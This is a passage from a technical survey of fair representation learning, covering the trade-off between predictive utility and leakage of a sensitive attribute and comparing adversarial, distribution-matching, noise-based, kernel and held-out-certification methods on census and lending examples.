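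The lender's files are different because repayment does not determine A. At zero leakage the ceiling is 0.941 bits, above the true maximum of 0.771. It is exact only at the full-utility end of the frontier, where leakage is 0.030 bits. The paper also constructs encoders that guarantee a utility of H(Y | A) − H(A | Y) + ε when r is large. In the lender's files that guarantee is negative at zero leakage and only slightly positive at 0.030 bits, so neither result is very informative about the trade-off there.

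Allowing a little leakage can matter more when the encoder sees only X. Suppose X has two values, and A = 1 is more common with one than with the other. Any Z that gives information about X then also gives information about A, so full invariance leaves no utility. Zamani, Changizi and colleagues show that this happens whenever the matrix of probabilities P(A | X) is invertible, which requires X and A to have the same number of values.

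Zamani, Özgür and Skoglund (2025), in *On Information Theoretic Fairness With A Bounded Point-Wise Statistical Parity Constraint*, worked out how utility grows from zero in this case. Their cap applies to every value z separately:

Σ_a (P(a | z) − P(a))² / P(a) ≤ ε²

When A is binary, ε is small and the cap on compression is loose, the best utility is about ½ε²σ², where σ is a singular value of a matrix built from P(Y | X) and P(A | X). This value is large when X is more informative about Y than about A. The best encoder leaks about ½ε², so each bit of leakage allows about σ² bits of utility. In the paper's example, X has two values. Switching from one to the other raises the probability of one value of Y from 25% to 40%, but raises the probability of one value of A only from 27.5% to 32%. This makes σ 3.2, so each bit of leakage allows about ten bits of utility.

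Near zero, this frontier is a straight line through the origin, unlike the regression curve, which starts out vertical. The result holds only for very small caps. In the example, the encoder behind the formula would need negative probabilities once ε exceeds about 0.024, although the paper plots the approximation up to 0.05. Real inputs also usually have far more possible values than A, so P(A | X) is not invertible and some utility can remain under full invariance.

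### What the penalty weight controls

A cap ε fixes a position on the frontier, while a penalty weight λ fixes only a slope. Minimising the loss plus λ times the leakage leads to the point where one more unit of leakage would increase utility by λ units, and the location of that point depends on the data. For the regression frontier, the leakage at each λ follows from the bound that Zhao and colleagues derive for the penalised problem. With ρ = 0.5 and both variances equal to 1, the results are as follows.

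| λ | Share of A's variance explained | Share of Y's variance kept |
|---|---|---|
| Just above 0 | 25% | 100% |
| 1 | 6.7% | 93% |
| 2 | 2.8% | 88% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 85% |
| 4 | 0.9% | 83% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 78% |

Raising λ from 0 to 1 removes 18 percentage points of leakage, raising it from 1 to 2 removes another 4, and raising it from 2 to 3 removes just over 1. No finite λ gives full invariance, because the frontier is vertical at zero leakage. The effect of a given λ also depends on the units of A. If A is age and the lender records it in months instead of years, its variance is 144 times as large and the same λ is 144 times as strong.

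Trained networks respond just as unevenly. In Zhao and Gordon's experiment on Adult, the adversary had no visible effect on the parity gap at a weight of 0.1, and nearly all of the fall in the gap came as the weight rose from 0.1 to 5.

Wei and Niethammer (2020), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front*, observed that evenly spaced weights often produce clumps of similar solutions, and spaced their own weights roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. They also pointed out that most methods that enforce fairness during training use a penalty of this kind, so they miss any part of the frontier that curves inwards.

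The attainable region is convex because it allows randomizing between encoders. Training normally produces a single encoder, so the points it can reach need not form a convex region. In the earlier example, the three encoders had leakages of 0, 0.6 and 1 and losses of 10, 8 and 2, and no λ selected the second. If the lender uses the first encoder for 40% of applicants and the third for 60%, the leakage is also 0.6 but the loss is 5.2, so this mixture is better than the second encoder. Minimising the penalised loss cannot single out the mixture either, because at λ = 8 the first encoder, the third and every mixture of the two have the same penalised loss.

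A lender that does not want to randomize can use Chebyshev scalarization instead. Wei and Niethammer rescale error and unfairness to run from 0 to 1, multiply them by 1 − λ and λ respectively, and minimise the larger product. This method can reach every point on the frontier. With λ = 0.5 it selects the second of the three encoders, whose larger product is 0.375, compared with 0.5 for each of the others. It can also return a solution that ties with another on one measure and is worse on the other. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) reports that, for decision policies with two fairness measures, weighted sums also miss the non-convex parts of the frontier, while a version of the Chebyshev method reaches them.

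The more direct remedy is to train with the cap itself. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue for this whenever a requirement must be met. Their simplest example minimises cos x for x between 0° and 90°, subject to sin x ≤ ε. Every penalty weight leads to one end of the range or the other, but the solution lies between them.

Ramirez and colleagues also trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed penalty weights spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest gave averages between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest gave 75% or more. Their alternative method raises the weight during training while the model violates the requirement and lowers it when the model exceeds the requirement. The size of these adjustments also has to be chosen, but 15 of the same 20 values hit the 70% target.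 Accuracy was 84%, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest to the target. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a fixed weight that works, so the experiment mainly shows how sensitive the outcome is to the weight. The adjustments added about 5% to the training time.

Training with a cap has problems too. The adjusted weight can oscillate, and on the cosine example the method fails to converge without extra damping. A model that meets the cap on its training data may also exceed it on new data. If an adversary measures the leakage, the cap does not limit information that the adversary misses.

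## How the overlap of task and attribute information sets the cost

The more strongly Y and A depend on each other, the more utility is usually lost by making a representation invariant to A. Shkabrii and colleagues isolated this effect in an experiment that changed only the base-rate gap. As the gap grew from 5 to 45 points, their method's loss grew from 0.9 to 6.7 points of average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones. But even when Y and A are unrelated, it can be impossible for an encoder that receives only X to separate the information about Y in X from the information about A.

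### A loss without any correlation

Suppose Y and A are independent fair coins, each 0 or 1, and the encoder receives only their sum, X = Y + A.

| X | Frequency | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | Y and A are both 0 |
| 1 | 50% | One of them is 1, equally likely to be either |
| 2 | 25% | Y and A are both 1 |

Without a constraint, a classifier guesses Y correctly whenever X is 0 or 2 and half the time when X is 1, so its accuracy is 75%. To see what independence requires, compare how often the encoder gives each group a code z:

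P(z | A = 0) = ½ P(z | X = 0) + ½ P(z | X = 1)

P(z | A = 1) = ½ P(z | X = 1) + ½ P(z | X = 2)

These are equal only if P(z | X = 0) = P(z | X = 2), so an invariant encoder must encode 0 and 2 the same way. Only these two inputs reveal anything about Y, so accuracy falls to 50%. Z can still show whether X is 1, which is one bit of information about X, but that bit indicates only whether Y and A differ and doesn't help a classifier predict Y.

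The base-rate gap and the correlation ρ are both zero here, so the limits that depend only on the labels allow a loss of zero. Limits that take account of X can be much stricter. One is the version of the ρ² bound that replaces Y and A with their best predictions from X. Both predictions are X/2 in this example, so their correlation is 1 and the bound correctly implies that Z explains none of the variance of Y. Researchers have estimated the difference between the two kinds of limit on real datasets.

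Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, showed that the same comparison determines the cost for classifiers. If the groups are equally large and group 1 would otherwise have the higher approval rate, the best classifier under a parity penalty of weight λ predicts a positive label when

P(Y = 1 | x) − ½ > λ · (P(A = 1 | x) − ½)

The penalty raises the decision threshold for inputs that suggest group 1 and lowers it for inputs that suggest group 0. Changing a decision adds no expected error if both values of Y were equally likely given x, and adds one full error if x determined Y. The loss of accuracy is therefore small when the inputs that reveal A carry little information about Y.

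In the coin example, the two probabilities are equal for every x, so a λ below 1 changes no decisions, and at λ = 1 every classifier has the same penalised loss. The best attainable accuracy is 50% plus half the parity gap, so all the improvement over guessing comes from treating the groups differently.

### Giving the encoder the attribute

An encoder that also receives A can output Z = X − A, which equals Y. Z is then independent of A and predicts Y with 100% accuracy, so invariance does not reduce accuracy. Zhao's observation that predictors with and without A are equally accurate under parity therefore does not hold in general, though it does when X determines A, because A then adds no information beyond X.

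Access to A often reduces the loss without removing it. Suppose the lender's files contain only a postal district, East or West. The two groups are the same size, and 75% of group 1 and 25% of group 0 live in the East. In both groups, 50% of applicants from the East and 30% of those from the West repay. An encoder that receives only the district must treat East and West alike, which raises the squared error by 0.01.

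An encoder that also receives race can use three codes, each equally common in both groups.

| Code | Share of each group | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | East | East |
| 2 | 50% | West | East |
| 3 | 25% | West | West |

Only code 2 mixes applicants with different chances of repaying, so the extra squared error is 0.005, half as much.

A general formula covers both cases. Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, showed that the best fair predictor without access to A pairs inputs that are more common in one group with inputs that are more common in the other. It then gives both members of a pair the same prediction. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, derived the cost of each pair. Under full parity, their result implies

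extra squared error = TV · average of (h − h′)² / (d + d′)

Here h and h′ are the best unconstrained predictions for the two inputs in a pair, and TV is the total variation distance between the groups' distributions of X. The average is over the pairing that makes it smallest. For an input x, d measures how strongly x indicates one group. It is the absolute value of P(A = 1 | x)/w₁ − P(A = 0 | x)/w₀, where w₀ and w₁ are the groups' shares. The theorem assumes that predictions vary continuously, but the formula also gives the correct values for the two discrete examples, 0.01 for the districts and 0.125 for the coins.

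When X determines A, the formula reduces to the earlier w₀ · w₁ · W₂². *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026) likewise treats access to A in classification as the special case in which P(A = 1 | X) is always 0 or 1. Generali Lince and colleagues note that a noisy record of A falls between the two settings.

Generali Lince and colleagues warn that guessing A from X and then correcting for the guess as if it were the truth generally fails to produce parity. In the coin example, an encoder that guesses A and subtracts the guess from X outputs 0 when X is 0, 1 when X is 2, and 0 or 1 with equal probability when X is 1. An unconstrained guess at Y gives the same outputs, so the parity gap is still 50 points.

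Fair classification without access to the sensitive attribute A is also harder when data are limited. In simulations, *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (2024) found that the excess error of classifiers without access to A rose sharply as the permitted unfairness fell, while the excess error of those with access stayed relatively stable. The paper attributes this partly to errors in predicting A. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) reports a larger difference between classifiers with and without access to A on COMPAS than on its other dataset, and suggests that COMPAS's small size is the likely reason.

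Using A at run time requires a record of it for every new applicant, and the law may forbid its use. Divol and Gaucher give both as reasons to study predictors that don't use A. They call the direct use of A disparate treatment. The encoder Z = X − A is an example, because it gives two applicants with X = 1 different codes if they belong to different groups. The outside firms never learn anyone's race from Z, but the lender has already used race to compute Z. Whether this is legal depends on the jurisdiction and the purpose.

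Withholding A at run time does not stop a predictor from using it indirectly. Divol and Gaucher proved that the best fair predictor without A depends on x through the best prediction of Y and an estimate of group membership. Two loan applicants with the same chance of repaying can therefore receive different predictions because of a feature that is irrelevant to repayment but suggests their race. The fairness correction can even reverse the ranking of two applicants from the same group, which the best fair predictor with access to A never does.

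Many methods avoid the run-time problem by using A only during training, but they still need reliable records of A for the training data. Shkabrii and colleagues used photographs of celebrities, with attractiveness as Y and gender as A, and lowered the parity gap from 52.8 to 18.3 points. The gap was 28.0 points when 30% of the gender labels were missing, and the improvement disappeared when 30% were wrong.

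### Shared directions

Real inputs have many features, and usually only some of their information about Y is also information about A. *Understanding Fairness and Prediction Error through Subspace Decomposition and Influence Analysis* (Shi, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies the case where both Y and A depend on X through a few weighted sums of the features. Each weighted sum corresponds to a direction in feature space. Some directions carry information about Y, some about A, and some about both.

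Removing every direction that reveals A also removes the shared ones. Shi and colleagues therefore start with task directions that are perpendicular to all the directions of A, and add the shared directions back one at a time. They first prove that, once the directions of A are gone, the remaining information about Y lies in what is left of the original task directions. If Zₘ is the representation with m shared directions restored, their second theorem gives its squared error:

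E[(Y − E[Y | Zₘ])²] = noise + E[Var(E[Y | X] | Zₘ)]

The noise is the error that remains even when predicting from all of X. The other term is the part of the best prediction's variation that Zₘ doesn't capture. This term can't increase with m, because each representation contains the previous one.

According to the paper, this term reaches zero once all the shared directions are restored. This holds only if the other task directions are perpendicular to A's, which they may not be. For example, suppose the features are independent and Gaussian with equal variance, and Y and A each depend on one direction, 60° apart. There is no shared direction to restore, but removing A's direction still loses 25% of Y's variance, as in the earlier example with ρ = 0.5.

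*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) presents SPLICE, a method that removes linear information about A while exactly preserving the covariance between X and Y. In the 60° example, this means stretching the surviving direction until the covariance matches the original. Stretching adds no information, so Z still explains only 75% of Y's variance.

The third theorem of Shi and colleagues concerns fairness. They measure the dependence between the prediction f and a binary A by distance covariance, which is zero only under independence. For two equally large groups, their formula is

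dCov²(f, A) = ½ · (E|f₁ − f₀| − E|f − f′|)

The first average is the distance between predictions for random members of different groups, and the second is the distance between predictions for any two random people. The paper gives a version for groups of any size, with 2p(1 − p) in place of ½, where p is one group's share. That version is wrong for unequal groups. The correct expression is

dCov²(f, A) = 2p²(1 − p)² · (2E|f₁ − f₀| − E|f₁ − f₁′| − E|f₀ − f₀′|)

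where the last two averages compare people within the same group.

The theorem also states that predictions are independent of A when there are no shared directions. This is true if the remaining directions are independent of the removed ones, as with uncorrelated Gaussian features, but it can fail otherwise. If the lender's files contain a race column, that column alone determines A, so the method treats it as A's only direction and removes nothing else, as in fairness through unawareness.

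Shi and colleagues used a simulation to measure the error and the gap between groups as they restored the shared directions. They generated 5,000 cases with ten features. Eight directions carried information about the task and eight about A, with six in common. Averaged over 30 runs, each restored direction brought the regression closer to one trained on all the features and lowered its error. The difference between the groups' errors grew, as did the distance between their distributions of Z. The same pattern appeared in a harder test with 30 features, where non-linear terms violated the method's assumptions. With the original features, that test had a root-mean-square error of 3.18 and a gap of 3.06 between the groups' errors. The theorems guarantee that the error falls, but not that unfairness rises at every step.

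Shi and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one that removes the directions of A without protecting the task. They used two real datasets, Adult and Bank. In Adult, A is gender. In Bank, the task is to predict whether a client will open a deposit, and A is whether the client is over 25. The parity gaps are differences in average predicted probabilities.

| Method | Adult: accuracy | Adult: parity gap | Bank: accuracy | Bank: parity gap |
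|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on X | 84.9% | 17.4 points | 91.2% | 6.7 points |
| Removing directions of A | 70.5% | 4.3 points | 70.8% | 1.0 points |
| Restoring shared directions | 76.9% | 3.8 points | 89.7% | 0.5 points |

The gains over the earlier method are large, but that method is a weak baseline. About three-quarters of the people in Adult earn less than $50,000, so predicting a low income for everyone is about 75% accurate and leaves no parity gap. On Bank, predicting that nobody opens a deposit is about 88% accurate. Zhao and Gordon's adversarial network also came close to parity in its decisions on Adult while losing only about one point of accuracy, so most of the eight-point loss here does not come from overlap in the data.

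### Increasing the overlap step by step

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, controlled the overlap directly. They generated inputs from three independent Gaussian coordinates. To assign the attribute, they mixed the first coordinate with random noise to get a score, then split the scores into four groups of equal size, one for each attribute value. They raised the correlation between the score and the first coordinate from 0 to 1 in nine steps. The other two coordinates were always independent of the attribute.

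A fixed non-linear function turned the coordinates and the attribute A into an input X of 16 numbers, from which a neural probe could identify A perfectly. At each step, Simai and colleagues trained a new autoencoder on 6,000 examples. Its encoder reduced X to four numbers, and its decoder rebuilt X from those numbers and A. The training loss was the reconstruction error plus an HSIC penalty with weight 50.

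The neural probe's accuracy on Z stayed near chance (25%) at every step. The two independent coordinates remained almost perfectly recoverable from Z throughout. The first coordinate gradually became harder to recover, although Z kept most of the information about it up to a correlation of 0.5.

This is close to what the theory predicts. X determines A here, so the best possible encoder matches ranks across the four groups, as in the earlier regression formula. A fully invariant Z can therefore explain at most about 78% of the first coordinate's variance at a correlation of 0.5 and about 11% at a correlation of 1. Z can still explain some variance at a correlation of 1 because A then determines only which quarter the coordinate falls in, and Z can encode its rank within that quarter.

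The decoder's output degraded just as smoothly. Simai and colleagues gave the decoder a different value of A and compared its output with the input that the same three coordinates would have produced under that value. The squared error rose from 0.011 at a correlation of 0 to 0.056 at 0.5 and 0.206 at 1. Leaving the input unchanged would have given an error of about 1.5.

Because X always determined A, the experiment does not test the kind of loss in the coin example, where X mixes unrelated variables. Its data were also synthetic, with the overlap confined to one known coordinate. In language-model embeddings, the overlap is usually unknown and varies with how skewed the sample is and how well the model separates the two kinds of information. Simai and colleagues measured the overlap in one case, using language-model prompts. Topic alone predicted whether a prompt was toxic with 71.4% accuracy,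 compared with 50% by chance, so no method could remove all the information about toxicity and still preserve the topic exactly.

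## Ways of enforcing independence and where each falls short

An encoder can lose more accuracy, or leak more, than the overlap between the target Y and the sensitive attribute A requires. This is partly because nobody can compute the dependence between A and a long representation vector Z exactly, so training methods rely on substitutes. Common ones are an adversary's error, a distance between the groups' samples, a limit on total information and a simplified kernel measure. Each misses some leakage or penalises harmless information.

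### Adversarial training

Apart from the scaling of the weights, Sadeghi and colleagues write the objective of adversarial training, with g as the adversary, as

minimise over encoders: L_Y − λ · (minimum over g of L_A)

L_Y is the error in predicting Y, and L_A is the adversary's error in predicting A. Training the adversary lowers L_A, while training the encoder raises L_A even for the best adversary.

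If L_A is cross-entropy and the adversary is optimal, L_A equals H(A) − I(Z; A). H(A) does not depend on the encoder, so minimizing the objective is equivalent to minimizing L_Y + λ · I(Z; A), which has the penalty the lender wants. In practice, the adversary is a network updated in alternation with the encoder, and it is rarely optimal.

This arrangement can be unstable. Suppose Z is a single number, positive for group 1 and negative for group 0, and the adversary has learned this rule. The encoder can increase the adversary's error by reversing every sign. The adversary then assigns high probability to the wrong group for everyone, but Z reveals A as clearly as before. Because cross-entropy has no upper limit, the encoder's loss is lower in this case than when the adversary can only guess. Once the adversary has learned the new rule, the encoder can reverse the signs again.

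Sinigaglia, Ceccon and colleagues (2025), in *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers*, describe a variant by Roy and Boddeti that trains the encoder to make the adversary's prediction as uncertain as possible, which removes the incentive to reverse signs. Adversarial training was also unstable in experiments by Sadeghi and colleagues, where the results of encoders trained on census data varied widely across five random seeds.

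An adversary with squared-error loss has a flaw that better training cannot fix. Its best prediction is the average of A given Z, so its lowest error is

Var(A) − Var(E[A | Z])

Sadeghi and colleagues prove that an encoder maximises the adversary's error exactly when E[A | Z] is the same for every Z, which is a weaker condition than independence. Suppose the lender's applicants are 25, 45 or 65 years old in equal numbers, and Z shows only whether someone is 45. The average age is 45 either way, so the adversary can do no better than guess 45 for everyone. Yet Z contains 0.92 of the 1.58 bits needed to specify age.

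The flaw disappears if the adversary predicts a separate 0-or-1 indicator for each age. The average of an indicator is a probability, so if the averages are the same for every representation, age is independent of the representation. If age is continuous, it has to be grouped into bands, and it can still depend on the representation within each band.

Sadeghi and colleagues designed a synthetic dataset to expose this flaw. The inputs were cosines of four hidden Gaussian variables, with a little noise, and A included the sines of two of those variables. Given the cosine, the sine is equally likely to be positive or negative, so its average is zero, but its size is almost fully determined. Encoders trained against squared-error adversaries covered only a small part of the frontier and did not approach independence at any λ.

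### Matching the groups' distributions

Distribution matching, such as the MMD penalty of Louizos and colleagues, needs no adversary. But training only makes the MMD small, and a small MMD guarantees much less than an MMD of zero.

Suppose Z is a number with two decimals whose last digit is always even in group 0. Group 1 has the same distribution shifted up by 0.01, so its last digit is always odd. Under a Gaussian kernel of width 1, numbers 0.01 apart are almost identical, so the squared MMD is at most 0.0001 out of a possible 2. But a probe can identify every applicant's group from the last digit. A much narrower kernel would detect the difference, but it would need far more data because most pairs of points would have a similarity near zero.

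Sinigaglia and colleagues match distributions through their characteristic functions. The characteristic function at frequency t is the average of e^(i⟨t, Z⟩), a complex number that combines the average cosine and the average sine of ⟨t, Z⟩. Distributions with the same characteristic function are identical. The method draws k random frequencies and adds this penalty to the loss:

Σ_a (1/k) Σ_j | φ_a(t_j) − exp(−‖t_j‖²/2) |²

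Here φ_a is the characteristic function of Z in group a, estimated from the training batch, and the exponential is the characteristic function of a standard normal distribution. The penalty therefore pulls every group towards the same normal distribution, which according to the paper makes training simpler and more stable than matching the groups to each other. This need not reduce accuracy, because the target applies to each group as a whole, and repayers and non-repayers within a group can still occupy different parts of the distribution.

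When the frequencies are drawn from a probability density, this distance is an MMD with a corresponding kernel, according to the paper's appendix. With standard normal frequencies, it would miss the last-digit code too. The number of frequencies needed for a reliable estimate also grows rapidly with the dimension of Z. Sinigaglia and colleagues tried one, two and three dimensions and found that the penalty worked better with fewer dimensions. They acknowledge that high-dimensional data remain a problem.

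They also propose a penalty that takes less computation and matches only the mean and variance of each coordinate across values of A. If the means are equal, a logistic regression trained to predict A from Z gives every coordinate a weight of zero. This is because the slope of the loss at zero weights depends only on the covariance between Z and A, which is zero. The loss is convex, so no other weights do better.

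The theorem does not cover a logistic regression trained to predict Y. Suppose Z is a credit score. In group 0, half the applicants score 1 and half score −1. In group 1, a fifth score 2 and the rest score −0.5. Both groups have mean 0 and variance 1, so the penalty is the same as if their distributions were identical. But a lender who approves everyone with a positive score approves 50% of group 0 and 20% of group 1.

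Fair normalizing flows, an earlier method by Balunović and colleagues, compare the distributions more directly. They use invertible networks, so the density of Z can be calculated from the density of X, which gives an upper bound on the parity gap of any classifier. But the bound is only as good as the estimate of the density of X. The method also needs a separate network for each group, so it requires A for every new applicant. Sinigaglia and colleagues report that their characteristic-function method equalled or beat fair normalizing flows on four datasets without using A at run time.

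### Limiting the total information

Adding a little noise would destroy the last-digit code. If the encoder adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the groups are equally large, the best possible probe identifies the group correctly at most 52% of the time.

Suppose an encoder produces a vector of length at most C and adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate. By the standard formula for the capacity of a noisy channel, the noisy vector carries at most 0.72/σ² bits of information about anything, including the sensitive attribute A. For σ = 10, that is 0.007 bits. This limit applies to every probe, but only if each applicant is encoded once, because averaging several noisy copies would cancel some of the noise.

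The noise also removes information that has nothing to do with A. Variational autoencoders, which add noise of a learned size, have a term in their loss that bounds the total information I(Z; X, A). That total has two parts:

I(Z; X, A) = I(Z; A) + I(Z; X | A)

The information Z carries about an applicant consists of leakage about A and whatever Z reveals beyond A, which is harmless and often useful. A cap on the total limits both. In the lender's files, the encoder with three codes leaks nothing about race. Even if the files contained only race and repayment, its codes would carry 0.94 bits of harmless information, so any cap below that would rule it out.

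Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, found it impractical to limit leakage by capping the total information in Z. They wanted to keep the parity gap of every classifier on Adult below 20 points. By a formula from *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes*, leakage of at most 0.0064 bits is sufficient. They enforced this by capping the total, so Z could hold at most 0.0064 bits about the entire census record. The parity gap stayed near zero, but income predictions were poor, partly because the formula's limit is stricter than necessary. Pinsker's inequality implies that a 20-point gap on Adult requires at least 0.026 bits of leakage, so the cap could have been four times as high.

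Other methods try to penalise only the leakage. One by Moyer and colleagues gives A to the decoder and penalises the total information in Z, but reduces the penalty according to how well the decoder rebuilds X. Details that Z supplies beyond A therefore lower the penalty. Luo and colleagues point out that the method's estimate of leakage depends on the quality of the decoder. They also tested the estimator from *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes* and found that it tended to overestimate the harmless information and so underestimate leakage.

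*FairNVT* (Tang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) adds noise to only one part of the representation. It attaches two sets of small trainable layers to a frozen vision model, one trained to predict Y and the other to predict A. It clips the second output to a fixed length, adds Gaussian noise and joins the result to the first output. The noise doesn't degrade the task information in the first output, but it also gives no guarantee about any trace of A there. To reduce any such trace, *FairNVT* relies on an HSIC penalty and a penalty on the parity gap. Dropping the noisy part could only reduce leakage, so the reason to keep it would be any task information it still carries.

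Sinigaglia and colleagues compare several of these approaches on Adult, with gender as A. The probe is a neural network.

| Method | Accuracy on income | Probe accuracy on gender |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the commonest class | 75.2% | 67.5% |
| Adversarial training | 83.1% | 88.8% |
| MMD (variational fair autoencoder) | 84.2% | 88.2% |
| Information limit (Moyer and colleagues) | 84.2% | 77.6% |
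| Characteristic functions | 85.0% | 67.8% |
| Means and variances only | 85.0% | 67.9% |

The two older methods left gender easy to predict without predicting income any more accurately. Probe accuracy can miss leakage when one group is larger, so the last two rows may not be as close to invariant as they look. For example, if Z raises the probability that someone is a woman from 33% to 45%, the best guess is still that the person is a man, and the probe's accuracy does not change.

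### A kernel encoder with an exact solution

The methods above train neural networks by gradient descent, which may stop at a poor solution. Sadeghi and colleagues chose a measure of dependence simple enough for the best encoder to have a formula. HSIC sums the squared covariances between functions of Z and functions of A. Their version keeps the functions of A but uses the coordinates of Z as they are:

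Dep(Z, A) = Σ_j Σ_β Cov(Z_j, β(A))²

where β runs over a basis of functions of A. They measure utility in the same way, with Y in place of A, and maximise

(1 − λ) · Dep(Z, Y) − λ · Dep(Z, A)

Each coordinate of Z is a weighted sum of an applicant's similarities to the n training applicants. Let K_X, K_Y and K_A be the n × n tables of similarities between the training applicants' inputs, targets and attributes, and let H be the matrix that subtracts the average. Factor K_X as LLᵀ. The values of one coordinate on the training data are then Lu for some vector u, and its estimated dependence on A is

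(1/n²) · uᵀLᵀH K_A H L u

This is quadratic in u. Full HSIC would apply a second kernel to Z, and the expression would no longer be quadratic.

The method also requires the coordinates to be uncorrelated, with variance 1. Otherwise the encoder could raise its score by multiplying Z by a large number or by repeating a good coordinate. The condition on each coordinate is uᵀCu = 1, where C = (1/n)LᵀHL + γI and the small constant γ keeps the calculation stable. Maximising a quadratic expression under a quadratic condition leads to an eigenvalue problem:

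LᵀH[(1 − λ)K_Y − λK_A]HL u = τCu

Multiplying both sides by uᵀ shows that τ is the coordinate's contribution to the objective, up to a constant factor. The best r-dimensional encoder therefore uses the eigenvectors with the r largest values of τ.

The eigenvalues also determine how many dimensions Z should have. A coordinate with a negative eigenvalue τ adds more weighted dependence on A than on Y, so the encoder leaves it out. At λ = 0 no eigenvalue is negative, so every coordinate stays, and as λ approaches 1 only coordinates with no measured dependence on A remain.

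The earlier Gaussian example, where Y and A have variance 1 and correlation 0.5, can be solved by hand if β is restricted to linear functions. At λ = 0.5, the best coordinate has τ = 0.43 and explains 93% of Y's variance and 6.7% of A's, which matches the exact frontier at equal weights. The only other direction related to Y or A explains 6.7% of Y's variance and 93% of A's. Its τ is −0.43, so the encoder drops it. When Sadeghi and colleagues instead fixed the dimension at 15 for every λ in their experiment with cosines, the trade-off was worse and the representation never reached independence.

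Dep(Z, A) is zero whenever the average of Z is the same for every value of A, which is weaker than independence. Sadeghi and colleagues therefore assume that Z and the functions of A are jointly close to normal, in which case zero covariance implies independence. They argue that Z is a projection of a very long vector onto a few dimensions, and that such projections tend to look normal. This assumption is doubtful because the theory concerns typical projections, while the encoder selects unusual ones. Also, a function of a binary attribute takes only two values, so it cannot be close to normal.

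The kernel measure fails to detect dependence when the average of Z is the same for every A, whereas the squared-error adversary fails when the average of A is the same for every Z. In the experiment with cosines, the average cosine varies with the sine, so the kernel measure detected the dependence that the adversaries missed. If Z were the sine and A the cosine, the kernel measure would be zero and the adversary would detect the dependence.

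Sadeghi and colleagues tested the encoder on three real problems and compared it with methods published between 2017 and 2019. Two of the problems used Folktables, a collection of US census data, with employment as Y and age as A. The Washington sample has 76,225 people and the New York sample has 196,967. The third problem used CelebA, about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, with high cheekbones as Y and four combinations of age and gender as A. Kernel methods don't work well on raw pixels, so a network trained to predict Y first reduced each photograph to 256 numbers.

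The kernel encoder had the best trade-off overall and gave stable results. On the New York data it missed part of the frontier, possibly because it uses a penalty weight instead of a cap. A neural network trained with full HSIC did worse, even though HSIC is the better measure, because gradient descent did not find the best solution. On CelebA, an earlier closed-form method that detects only linear dependence did equally well, as expected when both Y and A are categories. The experiments on real data measured fairness by how much one classifier's predictions varied between groups. They did not probe Z for A, so they give little evidence about leakage to other classifiers.

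### A guarantee from held-out data

An encoder can also keep the parity gap within a limit on its training data but exceed that limit on new data. To address this, Luo and colleagues propose FRG, which lets the user choose a limit ε on the parity gap and a failure probability δ. FRG either returns an encoder or reports that it found no solution. The probability of returning an encoder that lets some classifier exceed ε is meant to be at most δ.

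FRG sets aside a tenth of its training data. On the rest, it trains a variational autoencoder, with an adversary's estimated parity gap as a constraint, and then trains an adversary to predict A from the finished encoder's output. The adversary is trained to predict A because a classifier that does so is the worst case for parity. For a binary A, the parity gap of any yes-or-no prediction Ŷ equals |Cov(Ŷ, A)| / Var(A), so the gap is largest for the classifier whose predictions covary most with A.

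The test then applies this adversary to the held-out people. It forms m pairs with one person from each group, and records the difference between the two predictions in each pair. With d̄ as the average difference and s as its standard deviation, Student's t-test gives the interval

d̄ ± t · s/√m

where t depends on δ. FRG returns the encoder only if the whole interval lies between −ε and ε. It does not try again after a failure, since repeated tests would eventually pass an unfair encoder by luck.

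The width of the interval means the encoder has to remove more of the sensitive attribute than the limit alone would require. On Adult, the held-out data contain about 800 people from the smaller group. With δ = 0.1 and an adversary whose predictions are evenly split, the interval extends about 4 points on each side, so certifying a limit of 8 points requires a measured gap of no more than about 4.

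The test accounts for sampling error but assumes the best possible adversary. With a poor adversary, an encoder that still reveals the sensitive attribute would pass. For example, about two-thirds of the people in the Adult dataset are men, so an adversary trained for accuracy might predict that everyone is a man. Its measured gap would then be zero, even if another classifier could use Z to distinguish men from women.

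Luo and colleagues compared FRG with six other methods on the Adult dataset, the health records of 55,000 patients and census data for 195,000 Californians. The sensitive attribute A was gender in the first two datasets and marital status in the third. They trained each method 20 times at each limit, with δ = 0.1. FRG stayed within its limit in at least 90% of runs and returned an encoder in at least 90%. Each of the other methods either broke the limit in at least 10% of runs or predicted less accurately.

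Predicting A itself was the hardest task. Five of the six methods exceeded their limits more often on it than on ordinary tasks, especially when the limits were strict. These included the adversarial method of Madras and colleagues and the information-limiting method of Moyer and colleagues. The exception was FARE, which restricts Z to a finite set of codes so it can certify a limit without assuming a perfect adversary. However, the limits it certified were often several times looser than those requested.

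The comparison favours FRG somewhat, because Luo and colleagues chose the other methods' settings by their parity gap on an ordinary task, while FRG trains against an adversary directly. Twenty runs are also too few to confirm a 90% success rate, since even with no failures the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 14%.

Among the methods that reliably stayed within their limits, FRG tended to predict best. The paper measures predictions by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Some of the other methods offered a better trade-off on ordinary tasks in the health and California data, but exceeded their limits when the task was to predict A.

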